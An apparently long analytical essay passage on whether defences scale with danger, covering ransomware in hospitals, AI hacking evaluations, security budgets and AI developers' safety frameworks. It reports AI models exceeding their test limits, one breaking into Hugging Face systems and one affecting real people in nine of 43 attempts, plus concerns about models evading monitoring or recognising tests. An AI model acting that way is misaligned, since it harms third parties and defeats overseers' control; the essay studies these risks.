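| Who bears the risk | The person deciding whether to go out, and anyone they infect | Patients, who have no say in the hospital's security |
| Who can act | Almost anyone, immediately | Hospital managers, suppliers and regulators, over months or years |
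| Response | Visits to businesses fell by 60 per cent in six weeks | The main American rule is unfinished almost two years after its proposal |

The contrast suggests that people respond quickly when they can see the deaths, expect to be next and can act that day. Patients in an attacked hospital have good reason to want better security, but they can't install it. Managers can install it, but they don't share the patients' risk and seldom learn which patients the attack killed.

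The number of deaths could also explain much of the contrast. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, at least 15,000 times the estimate for Medicare patients in attacked hospitals, so even a strictly proportional response to ransomware would have been tiny by comparison. Congress approved $4.6 trillion for the pandemic, or at most $4.6 million per death. At that rate, the estimated 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients would justify spending about $190 million to $310 million over six years. A thousand average American hospitals would exceed that by spending 0.1 per cent of their revenue on security. This comparison is very crude, because most of the pandemic money went on economic relief, but it shows that the slow progress of one rule doesn't prove that hospitals neglect the danger relative to the number of deaths.

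The two cases also differ in every row of the table, so comparing them can't show which feature matters most. Covid-19 was new and contagious, and it dominated the news for months, whereas ransomware is a crime, so people can blame the criminal instead of the hospital. Staying at home is also a defence that people can start and stop at will, while a hospital may need years to replace old equipment.

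Evidence from within each case is more informative. The surveys by Bordalo and colleagues show that beliefs about lethality can be wrong by a factor of hundreds, and that they depend on people's memories as well as the number of deaths. The hospital studies show that patient deaths can rise while a defender's own losses stay almost the same. A stronger test would compare hospitals after attacks that caused similar disruption, only some of which led to a publicly confirmed death. Too few deaths have been confirmed to run this test yet.

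## How defenders responded to AI-assisted hacking

In 2026 AI models became much better at breaking into computer networks, and officials publicly warned about it. This is closer to Bob's situation than most worms or breaches are, because defenders heard that the danger was growing and could decide how much to spend before it reached them. The evidence is still incomplete, since British officials noticed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September, and the 2027 budgets will be more informative than those for 2026.

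### How much the danger rose

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can take control of them without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for the models to find.

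The table combines these results with earlier ones from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Model | Simulated network | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Small, weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Small, weakly defended | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Small, weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
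| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The attacks also became faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

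These tests measure what a model can do, not how much danger it poses to a real company. The institute switched off the safeguards that would normally limit what a criminal could do with the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

Tests by the AI security company Irregular also found a large improvement, though a smaller one. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on medium-difficulty challenges, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

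On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in real attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents. The NCSC said that AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new weaknesses. It thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

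The NCSC gave no figure for the rise. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that software makers were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI to look for old, familiar weaknesses without exploiting the newly discovered ones. But they leave wide uncertainty about how much the danger had grown.

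### Security budgets in 2026

The most useful figures on spending come from a yearly survey of American security chiefs by IANS, a research and advisory firm, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition, released on 15 September, covered 500 executives. The table compares its results, as reported in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026), with those for 2024 and 2025 from *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). For 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents whose budgets were cut is 100% minus the shares in the other groups.

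| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth in security budget | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Budget increased | 62% | 47% | 45% |
| Budget stayed flat | 26% | 39% | 45% |
| Budget cut | 12% | 14% | 10% |

On average, budgets grew slightly faster in 2026 than in 2025, but more slowly than in 2024, when no AI model could have completed even the institute's easier network. The median organisation's budget didn't grow.

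Suppose that security chiefs thought the danger had doubled. The average rise of 5 per cent then gives an elasticity of

ln 1.05 / ln 2 = 0.049 / 0.693 ≈ 0.07

This figure is only an illustration, because the survey didn't measure how dangerous defenders thought attackers had become. If they thought the danger had grown by 10 per cent, the same budgets would give an elasticity of about 0.5, and if by 5 per cent, the response would have been exactly proportional. The calculation also treats the whole budget increase as a response to the danger, even though budgets grew by 4 per cent the year before. If only the acceleration from 4 to 5 per cent was a response, the elasticity for a doubling of perceived danger falls to about 0.01.

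The survey's timing is another reason for caution. Companies had probably set many of their 2026 budgets before Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, and the survey came out before the rise in attacks that the NCSC described. Of the security chiefs, 64 per cent expected a larger budget in 2027, compared with the 45 per cent who got one in 2026, but some of the expected increases may not happen.

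The reasons organisations gave for the changes don't clearly support any of the three views. Among those with growing budgets, 48 per cent named increased business or operational risk as a reason. This gives Bob's view some support, but these organisations were only about a fifth of all those surveyed, and the category includes risks unrelated to hackers. Only 3 per cent named a major breach in their industry, which counts somewhat against the view that defence follows visible harm. Most organisations with shrinking budgets blamed companywide cost-cutting.

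Ability and willingness to pay seem to affect security budgets more than the threat from AI does. Budgets grew by an average of 14 per cent at companies backed by venture capital, 10 per cent at those owned by private equity firms, and 1 per cent at government bodies and non-profits. Differences in the threat from AI are unlikely to explain so large a gap. According to Muncaster, IANS concluded that the two most important factors were an organisation's ownership and its financial performance.

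Sixty-nine per cent of security chiefs chose AI as a priority for new spending, more than chose anything else. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, calls it their top priority, but Hinton notes that they could choose several. Choosing AI could also mean buying AI tools to detect intruders or buying software that stops employees from pasting secrets into a chatbot, which does little against a hacker. IANS's research director described organisations using interest in AI "as a lever" to get money for security, so some security chiefs may have chosen AI partly because finance departments will approve it.

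The survey's spending breakdown listed AI separately for the first time, at 3 per cent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because many organisations record AI spending under other headings or pay for it from another department's budget.

### Surveys that found larger increases

Other surveys differ on how fast budgets are growing. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* also found an average rise of 5 per cent, and 58 per cent of its respondents said their budgets were insufficient for AI-related risks. These respondents evidently see a danger they lack the money to reduce. A survey of about 300 security leaders by the consultancy BCG found that more than 80 per cent were still increasing their budgets into 2027, though BCG adds that the money must cover a much wider range of work.

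The largest increases appear in Exabeam (2026), a survey of 750 people responsible for security at organisations with at least 500 employees. It found that 95 per cent were raising their budgets, 74 per cent of them by double digits. Exabeam sells security software, so it benefits if customers believe that everyone else is spending more. But the survey covers 12 countries and leaves out small organisations, so some of the difference from the IANS survey could reflect real differences in spending.

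The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* likewise reports that buyers at big companies plan to spend significantly more on monitoring employees' use of AI and on models that find flaws. Large companies have more to lose and more money to spend, and IANS might miss a sharp response among them if most of its respondents work at smaller companies.

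Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that average security spending at retail and hospitality companies rose from 0.57 to 0.75 per cent of revenue during 2025, an increase of about 32 per cent in that share. However, the same benchmark puts IT spending at 3.9 per cent of revenue and security at 5.8 per cent of the IT budget, which implies security spending of only about 0.23 per cent of revenue. The averages probably come from different groups of respondents, so a change in who answered could explain much of the rise. The rise also came before the advances of 2026.

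The choice of survey makes little difference to the proportional claim, which requires an elasticity of 1. If perceived danger doubled, a 20 per cent rise in budgets would imply an elasticity of only 0.26, and the questionable 32 per cent would imply 0.40.

Gordon and Loeb's model shows that an elasticity well below 1 need not mean neglect. For the earlier firm with $1 million at stake, doubling the potential loss would raise the best level of spending by 48 per cent if protection followed the slow curve and by 20 per cent if it followed the halving curve. A rise of 5 per cent would fall short of both. But very small organisations could have good reason to do nothing. With the same values on the slow curve, a firm should spend nothing until its potential loss exceeds $20,000, so its best budget would still be zero if the danger doubled that loss from $10,000 to $20,000.

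Budgets also don't show whether defence has become cheaper. In the IANS survey, 91 per cent of security chiefs expected AI to make their teams more productive over the next 12 months. If they are right, a flat budget will buy more protection than before.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The same models that help attackers find flaws can help software makers find them first. Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The results so far suggest that finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4 per cent of these flaws were marked as fixed.

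That percentage will probably rise, since some of the reports may have been recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. It doesn't show that maintainers ignored the other 96 per cent. But an AI model can produce reports much faster than a small team can check them, write fixes and make sure nothing else breaks.

Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that this is now the main constraint on software security. He measures it with remediation coverage:

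coverage = flaws fixed / flaws identified

He calls the unfixed flaws the residue. Suppose a company used to find 100 flaws before each release and fix 60 of them. With AI it finds 1,000 and fixes 400. Its repairs have grown almost sevenfold, an elasticity of 0.82 with respect to flaws found. But its coverage has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, and its residue has grown from 40 flaws to 600.

The company's software is safer than it would have been without the AI, because the extra flaws existed before anyone found them. Whether its customers are safer than before depends on whether attackers can find the 600 remaining flaws. If they can't, the extra 340 repairs are a clear gain. If similar models let attackers find those flaws too, the residual loss could grow even though the company is fixing more flaws than ever.

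The remaining flaws may also be more dangerous than average. Companies tend to fix the easiest flaws first, and a flaw is often hard to fix because many parts of a program depend on the faulty code. That same dependence can make the flaw valuable to an attacker. Sistany concedes that there are exceptions, since some very dangerous flaws are easy to repair. Attackers would also want to steal a list of confirmed but unfixed flaws, so a company that searches more thoroughly also has to guard what it finds.

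AI can both find flaws and write repairs for them. Sistany cites research systems that produced plausible repairs, meaning ones that passed the available checks, for more than 80 per cent of the flaws in some tests. But researchers had already located those flaws and could reproduce them. The product's maker still has to test the repair, adapt it to older versions and persuade customers to install it. Sistany thinks these steps cost more than writing the repair, though he knows of no published cost breakdown that would prove it.

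Some large software makers now fix flaws at a much higher rate. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used free operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month, according to the head of the NCSC.

Probably the best news for Bob in 2026 was that the makers of some of the world's most widely used software, including Microsoft, increased the rate at which they found and fixed flaws by a larger proportion than the danger could plausibly have risen. But the number of repairs is a poor measure of what Microsoft gave up, because AI had made each flaw much cheaper to find. Microsoft might have looked for more flaws even if it thought attackers were no more dangerous than before.

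The repairs also protect only the customers who install them. One update can contain hundreds of fixes, so a customer's work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of flaws, but a larger update changes more of the system and gives administrators more to test. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches addressing decades of neglected problems. Verizon measured a fall in repairs in 2025, which suggests that many organisations were already struggling. Sistany adds that the share of listed flaws that organisations left entirely untouched rose from 12 to 16 per cent that year. Even the best-run organisations left most listed flaws open after a week.

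Software makers decide which flaws to ship with, but their customers bear much of the loss if an attacker finds one. Customers don't know which flaws a maker has left unfixed, so they can't factor the risk into the price they are willing to pay. European rules that took effect on 11 September 2026 require makers to give an early warning within 24 hours, but only once someone is actively exploiting a flaw. Until then, those rules don't require a maker to report a serious flaw that it has found and decided not to fix.

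A law that punished companies for leaving known flaws open could backfire, since the easiest way to comply would be to stop looking for them. CISA's June 2026 directive avoids this problem for US federal agencies. Its deadlines can start when an agency records a flaw on its own systems, before anyone has exploited it, and CISA already receives those records automatically. But the directive allows agencies to leave the least urgent flaws until the next major upgrade. Sistany thinks this is sensible when there are more flaws than staff can fix, though it makes leaving some known flaws open official policy.

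### Defences that were quick or cheap

Defenders can respond very quickly when nobody yet depends on the faulty product. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. It was designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

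The model found the weakness in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. The designers lost years of work, but no bank or government had to replace anything because nobody had deployed HAWK. If the weakness had been found after HAWK was built into millions of devices, the response would have been much more like the slow patching of old servers. The quick withdrawal is therefore good evidence for the value of testing early, but weaker evidence that people respond in proportion to danger, since giving up an unused candidate is much easier than switching off a system that people need.

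AI has also made a more permanent kind of defence less laborious. Programmers can sometimes write a mathematical proof that a program lacks a particular kind of flaw, and a computer can check every step of the proof. Proving the correctness of one small operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

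These proofs cover specific properties under stated conditions. One shows that certain simple test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which is much less than a guarantee that the library is secure. Sistany points out that a proof can't help if the programmers specified the wrong thing, for instance by trusting a part of the system they shouldn't have. Most software already in use was also written without a precise specification to check it against.

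A proof can rule out a whole class of flaw for as long as the code and the conditions stay the same, whereas someone who fixes flaws one by one has to keep deciding which to leave for later. If proofs become cheap enough for ordinary companies, residual loss could fall without a large rise in security budgets. For now, these proofs show that a strong defence has become affordable, but not that threatened organisations are choosing to buy it, because an AI developer and its partner chose to produce them.

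### How much damage a worm could do

Most organisations budget for ordinary attacks, but a single worm can cause more damage than thousands of them. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates how AI might change this risk. It covers worms that destroy data, as NotPetya did, and divides the risk into attackers' ability to build one, their willingness to release it and the damage that would follow. It identifies one rare and difficult technical step as the main obstacle for attackers, then examines a scenario in which AI allows a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to manage that step.

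GovAI asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about this scenario. Their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

On these estimates, a proportional response would mean raising defensive investment against worms by roughly 100 to 400 per cent. If it rose by only 5 per cent, in line with the average security budget, the elasticity would be between 0.03 and 0.07. But GovAI's estimates are conditional on the ability being widely available, and the comparison holds only if people believe that it already is. The NCSC said in November that the AI tools it had seen gave typical attackers no new capability. The models that did best in the AI Security Institute's tests normally run with safeguards,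 and developers have restricted access to some of the most capable ones.

The survey was a small pilot, and GovAI considers every figure highly uncertain. The respondents also disagreed about which policies on releasing and safeguarding models would reduce the risk most, so even people who agree that a threat has grown severalfold may not know what to spend money on.

The own-loss view predicts that defenders will raise their budgets less in response to the threat of a worm than to the threat of a targeted theft, even if the worm would do far more total damage, because most of that damage would fall on others.

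### Organisations that relied on being ignored

Many organisations have survived with poor security because skilled attackers didn't bother with them. Sistany credits the computer scientist Adam Chlipala with the clearest account of this. Experts who could find serious flaws were scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, which was the main reason most other software was safe. AI removes this protection by making that expertise easier to obtain.

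Suppose a criminal could expect to make $2,000 from attacking a small firm. If the attack required $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time, the criminal would leave the firm alone. If an AI model could do the same work for $168, the median cost in the institute's test, the attack would be profitable. The firm's defences would be no worse than before, but its chance of being attacked could rise from almost nothing to something substantial. (A real attack might cost much more than the test, because the criminal would have to get around safeguards or use a weaker model.)

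A well-informed firm would respond as soon as attacks became cheaper. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm whose potential loss rose from $10,000 to $100,000 should raise its security spending from nothing to about $12,400 under the slow curve or $17,900 under the halving curve. But a small firm can't easily observe what an attack on it would cost. If nobody has attacked it for ten years, it may reasonably but wrongly conclude that its defences are adequate, and the first convincing evidence that they aren't may be a successful attack.

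The NCSC has tried to supply that evidence earlier. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. On 1 December, following the institute's results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. It is too early to know whether these warnings will work better than the forecast of Code Red's return did.

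There is reason to expect a better response this time, because the recommended measures are mostly familiar and some cost little, so organisations don't have to wait for new defences to be invented. This fits Gooen's suggestion that companies have a backlog of cheap fixes to make once attacks get worse. But the organisations with the largest backlogs often have the least money or expertise, and in the IANS survey government and non-profit budgets grew by only 1 per cent.

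Waiting may also become riskier. The NCSC said current AI-assisted attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but future tools might be better at hiding. One of its technology chiefs, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. An organisation that puts off basic improvements until it suffers serious damage could have to make them during an attack that is harder to notice and leaves less time to respond.

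## Whether AI developers tighten safeguards as models become more dangerous

Most organisations can only defend themselves against AI-assisted attackers. AI developers can also weaken the attackers by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering those requests out or withholding the model. They also learn what a new model can do before anyone else. Bob's argument should therefore be more likely to hold for them than for a retailer that hears about the danger on the news.

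### How safety frameworks work

Many developers have adopted a safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to a model's abilities. The developer picks a dangerous ability and sets a capability threshold, the point at which its usual safeguards would no longer be enough. It then tests new models and adds stronger safeguards if a model crosses the threshold or the tests can't rule that out. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, found conditions for halting development in eight of 12 companies' policies.

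A company policy of tightening safeguards as models become more dangerous applies the proportional claim. Google DeepMind (2025) described its framework as "designed to address risks in proportion to their severity". In practice, the safeguards rise in steps. A model can become much more dangerous between two thresholds without triggering stronger safeguards, so the elasticity of defence is zero there and jumps at the next threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, adds a new kind of threshold in some areas, which may make the steps smaller. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

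OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) criticizes the framework for leaving it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide. A company can therefore fully comply and still have wide discretion over how much to invest in safeguards.

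The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covers models that people rely on so heavily that the models could carry out lasting sabotage, and one covers models that automate research. For the less demanding weapons threshold, Anthropic promises filters, controls on which trusted users can bypass the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

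The research threshold shows how hard it is to define danger in advance. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. If growth in computing power and efficiency normally produces a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an improvement of about 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition twice between April and July 2026 and admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

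### What happens if competitors do less

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

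Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. If it has a model that crosses the research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is probably the case people worry about most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks of other companies' models, its board and a separate trust must approve the decision.

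*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google's position is milder. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company acknowledges that its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

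A rival's carelessness is a better excuse for skipping safeguards against some dangers than others, and it is a weak one when the danger is losing control of a model. Suppose two developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this way, and safeguards would cut that to 1 per cent. The total risk is 19 per cent if neither developer has safeguards, 10.9 per cent if one does, and about 2 per cent if both do. One developer's safeguards therefore remove nearly as much risk when its rival has none (8.1 percentage points) as when its rival has them (8.9 points).

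Misuse is different because a criminal turned away by one company can go to the other, so filters at a single company may prevent very little. For accidents, the case for relaxing safeguards also depends on the claim that a company that falls behind can no longer make anyone else safer. That could be true, but outsiders can't easily check it, and a company that earns money by releasing models has an interest in believing it.

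### Safeguards that came before the harm

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, was dangerous enough to need them, but couldn't rule that out. Nobody had used the model to kill anyone, so Anthropic was responding to perceived lethality, as Bob expects.

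Anthropic took much longer to apply its protections everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters stayed off for these chats for about 11 months, until April 2026. Contractors are less likely than anonymous strangers to be building a weapon, so the gap may have done no harm. But anyone who judged Anthropic's defences by its announcement would have overestimated them.

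Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a clearer case. The company restricted the model to the organisations in Project Glasswing because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. None of the four thresholds in the company's current policy concerns hacking, so it seems to have responded to the danger without a rule requiring it to, and it gave up sales to do so. About two months later, in June, it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release. Filters that passed some requests to a weaker model replaced the restriction on who could use this class of model.

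Anthropic has also made some progress on testing its filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, on biological weapons filters. Better testing also helps only if the company then fixes the weaknesses it finds.

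The costliest step came on 30 November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Delaying a product that could be sold is a defensive investment, possibly a very large one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company had already been planning a policy on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027.

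The pause is good evidence that developers tighten safeguards as models become more dangerous, but it began too recently to show how long the company will bear the cost. It also applies to release, not development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing down but calls a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### OpenAI and the "Critical" rating

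On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only the High level. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company tightened its internal handling of Astra and tested safeguards and security controls more heavily.

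OpenAI took larger steps later that month. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It also restricted what models could access from inside its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

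By then, a different unreleased OpenAI model undergoing internal testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes both to this accident and to the tests of Astra. The tests support Bob's view, because they revealed a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, while the accident supports the view that defence comes after harm. Since the two came within weeks of each other, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed to the changes.

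In a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did, and the hacking safeguards used in Fable 5 were off. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing their reinforcement learning after incidents of this kind.

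OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra and then, in mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra. It rates both as Critical for hacking. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if it has sufficient safeguards. The AI Security Institute tested both models with those safeguards off, and the results show what an attacker who got past them could do.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards after a worse result, as the directional claim predicts, so the release doesn't show that it ignored the danger. Whether residual loss grew depends on how often people defeat the safeguards. If a model does ten times as much damage when misused, its safeguards must fail a tenth as often to keep the expected loss the same. OpenAI's leaders oversee the framework and recommend which safeguards are enough, so the public has to take much of this on trust.

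### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) as low, up from "very low" in February. The company did, then, recognise a growing danger.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld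 from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review but asked only for minor changes, and METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

A developer hasn't failed just because its models' low risk comes from their limited ability. Under Anthropic's policy, an early argument for safety may rely heavily on what the models can't do. Strong safeguards would be wasteful for a model too weak to do much harm. But this protection disappears as models improve, and the sufficiency claim holds only if other safeguards are ready by then.

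Developers may not have much time to tighten safeguards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's review of the previous report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluded that the February document didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

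On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Bob hopes companies will act on forecasts like this. But if METR is right about the July models, the first warning came almost four months before the filing.

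Developers may struggle to respond in proportion to a danger they can't measure. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. Other evidence suggested that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend. Misalignment is even harder to measure. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that a model with good test scores may just have learned to do well on the tests. Anthropic's own report lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

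Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. METR says Anthropic removed most of the details METR had found most informative about the speed of AI research, on the grounds that they could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves the public unable to judge whether the safeguards match the danger, which makes it harder to demand better ones.

### Staff who left

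Several safety researchers have concluded that safeguards aren't keeping up with the risks. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

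On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job.

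Outsiders can't settle that dispute, and resignations are a biased sample, because people satisfied with their employer's safeguards don't leave in protest. The dismissals still matter because outside evaluators depend on what employees tell them. The three said in a letter that they feared their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the company could perceive less danger while the danger rises.

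Some of those who stayed are also very worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk. MacAskill's reasoning about extinction implies that even a small reduction in a risk that large would justify a very expensive pause.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. It gives up these controls if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. People who download an open-weight model can run it without filters and train it to stop refusing requests.

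*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If the gap holds, an open model would match Claude Mythos Preview by about November 2026. The gap in general ability is narrower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days on 3 December for the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and at 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

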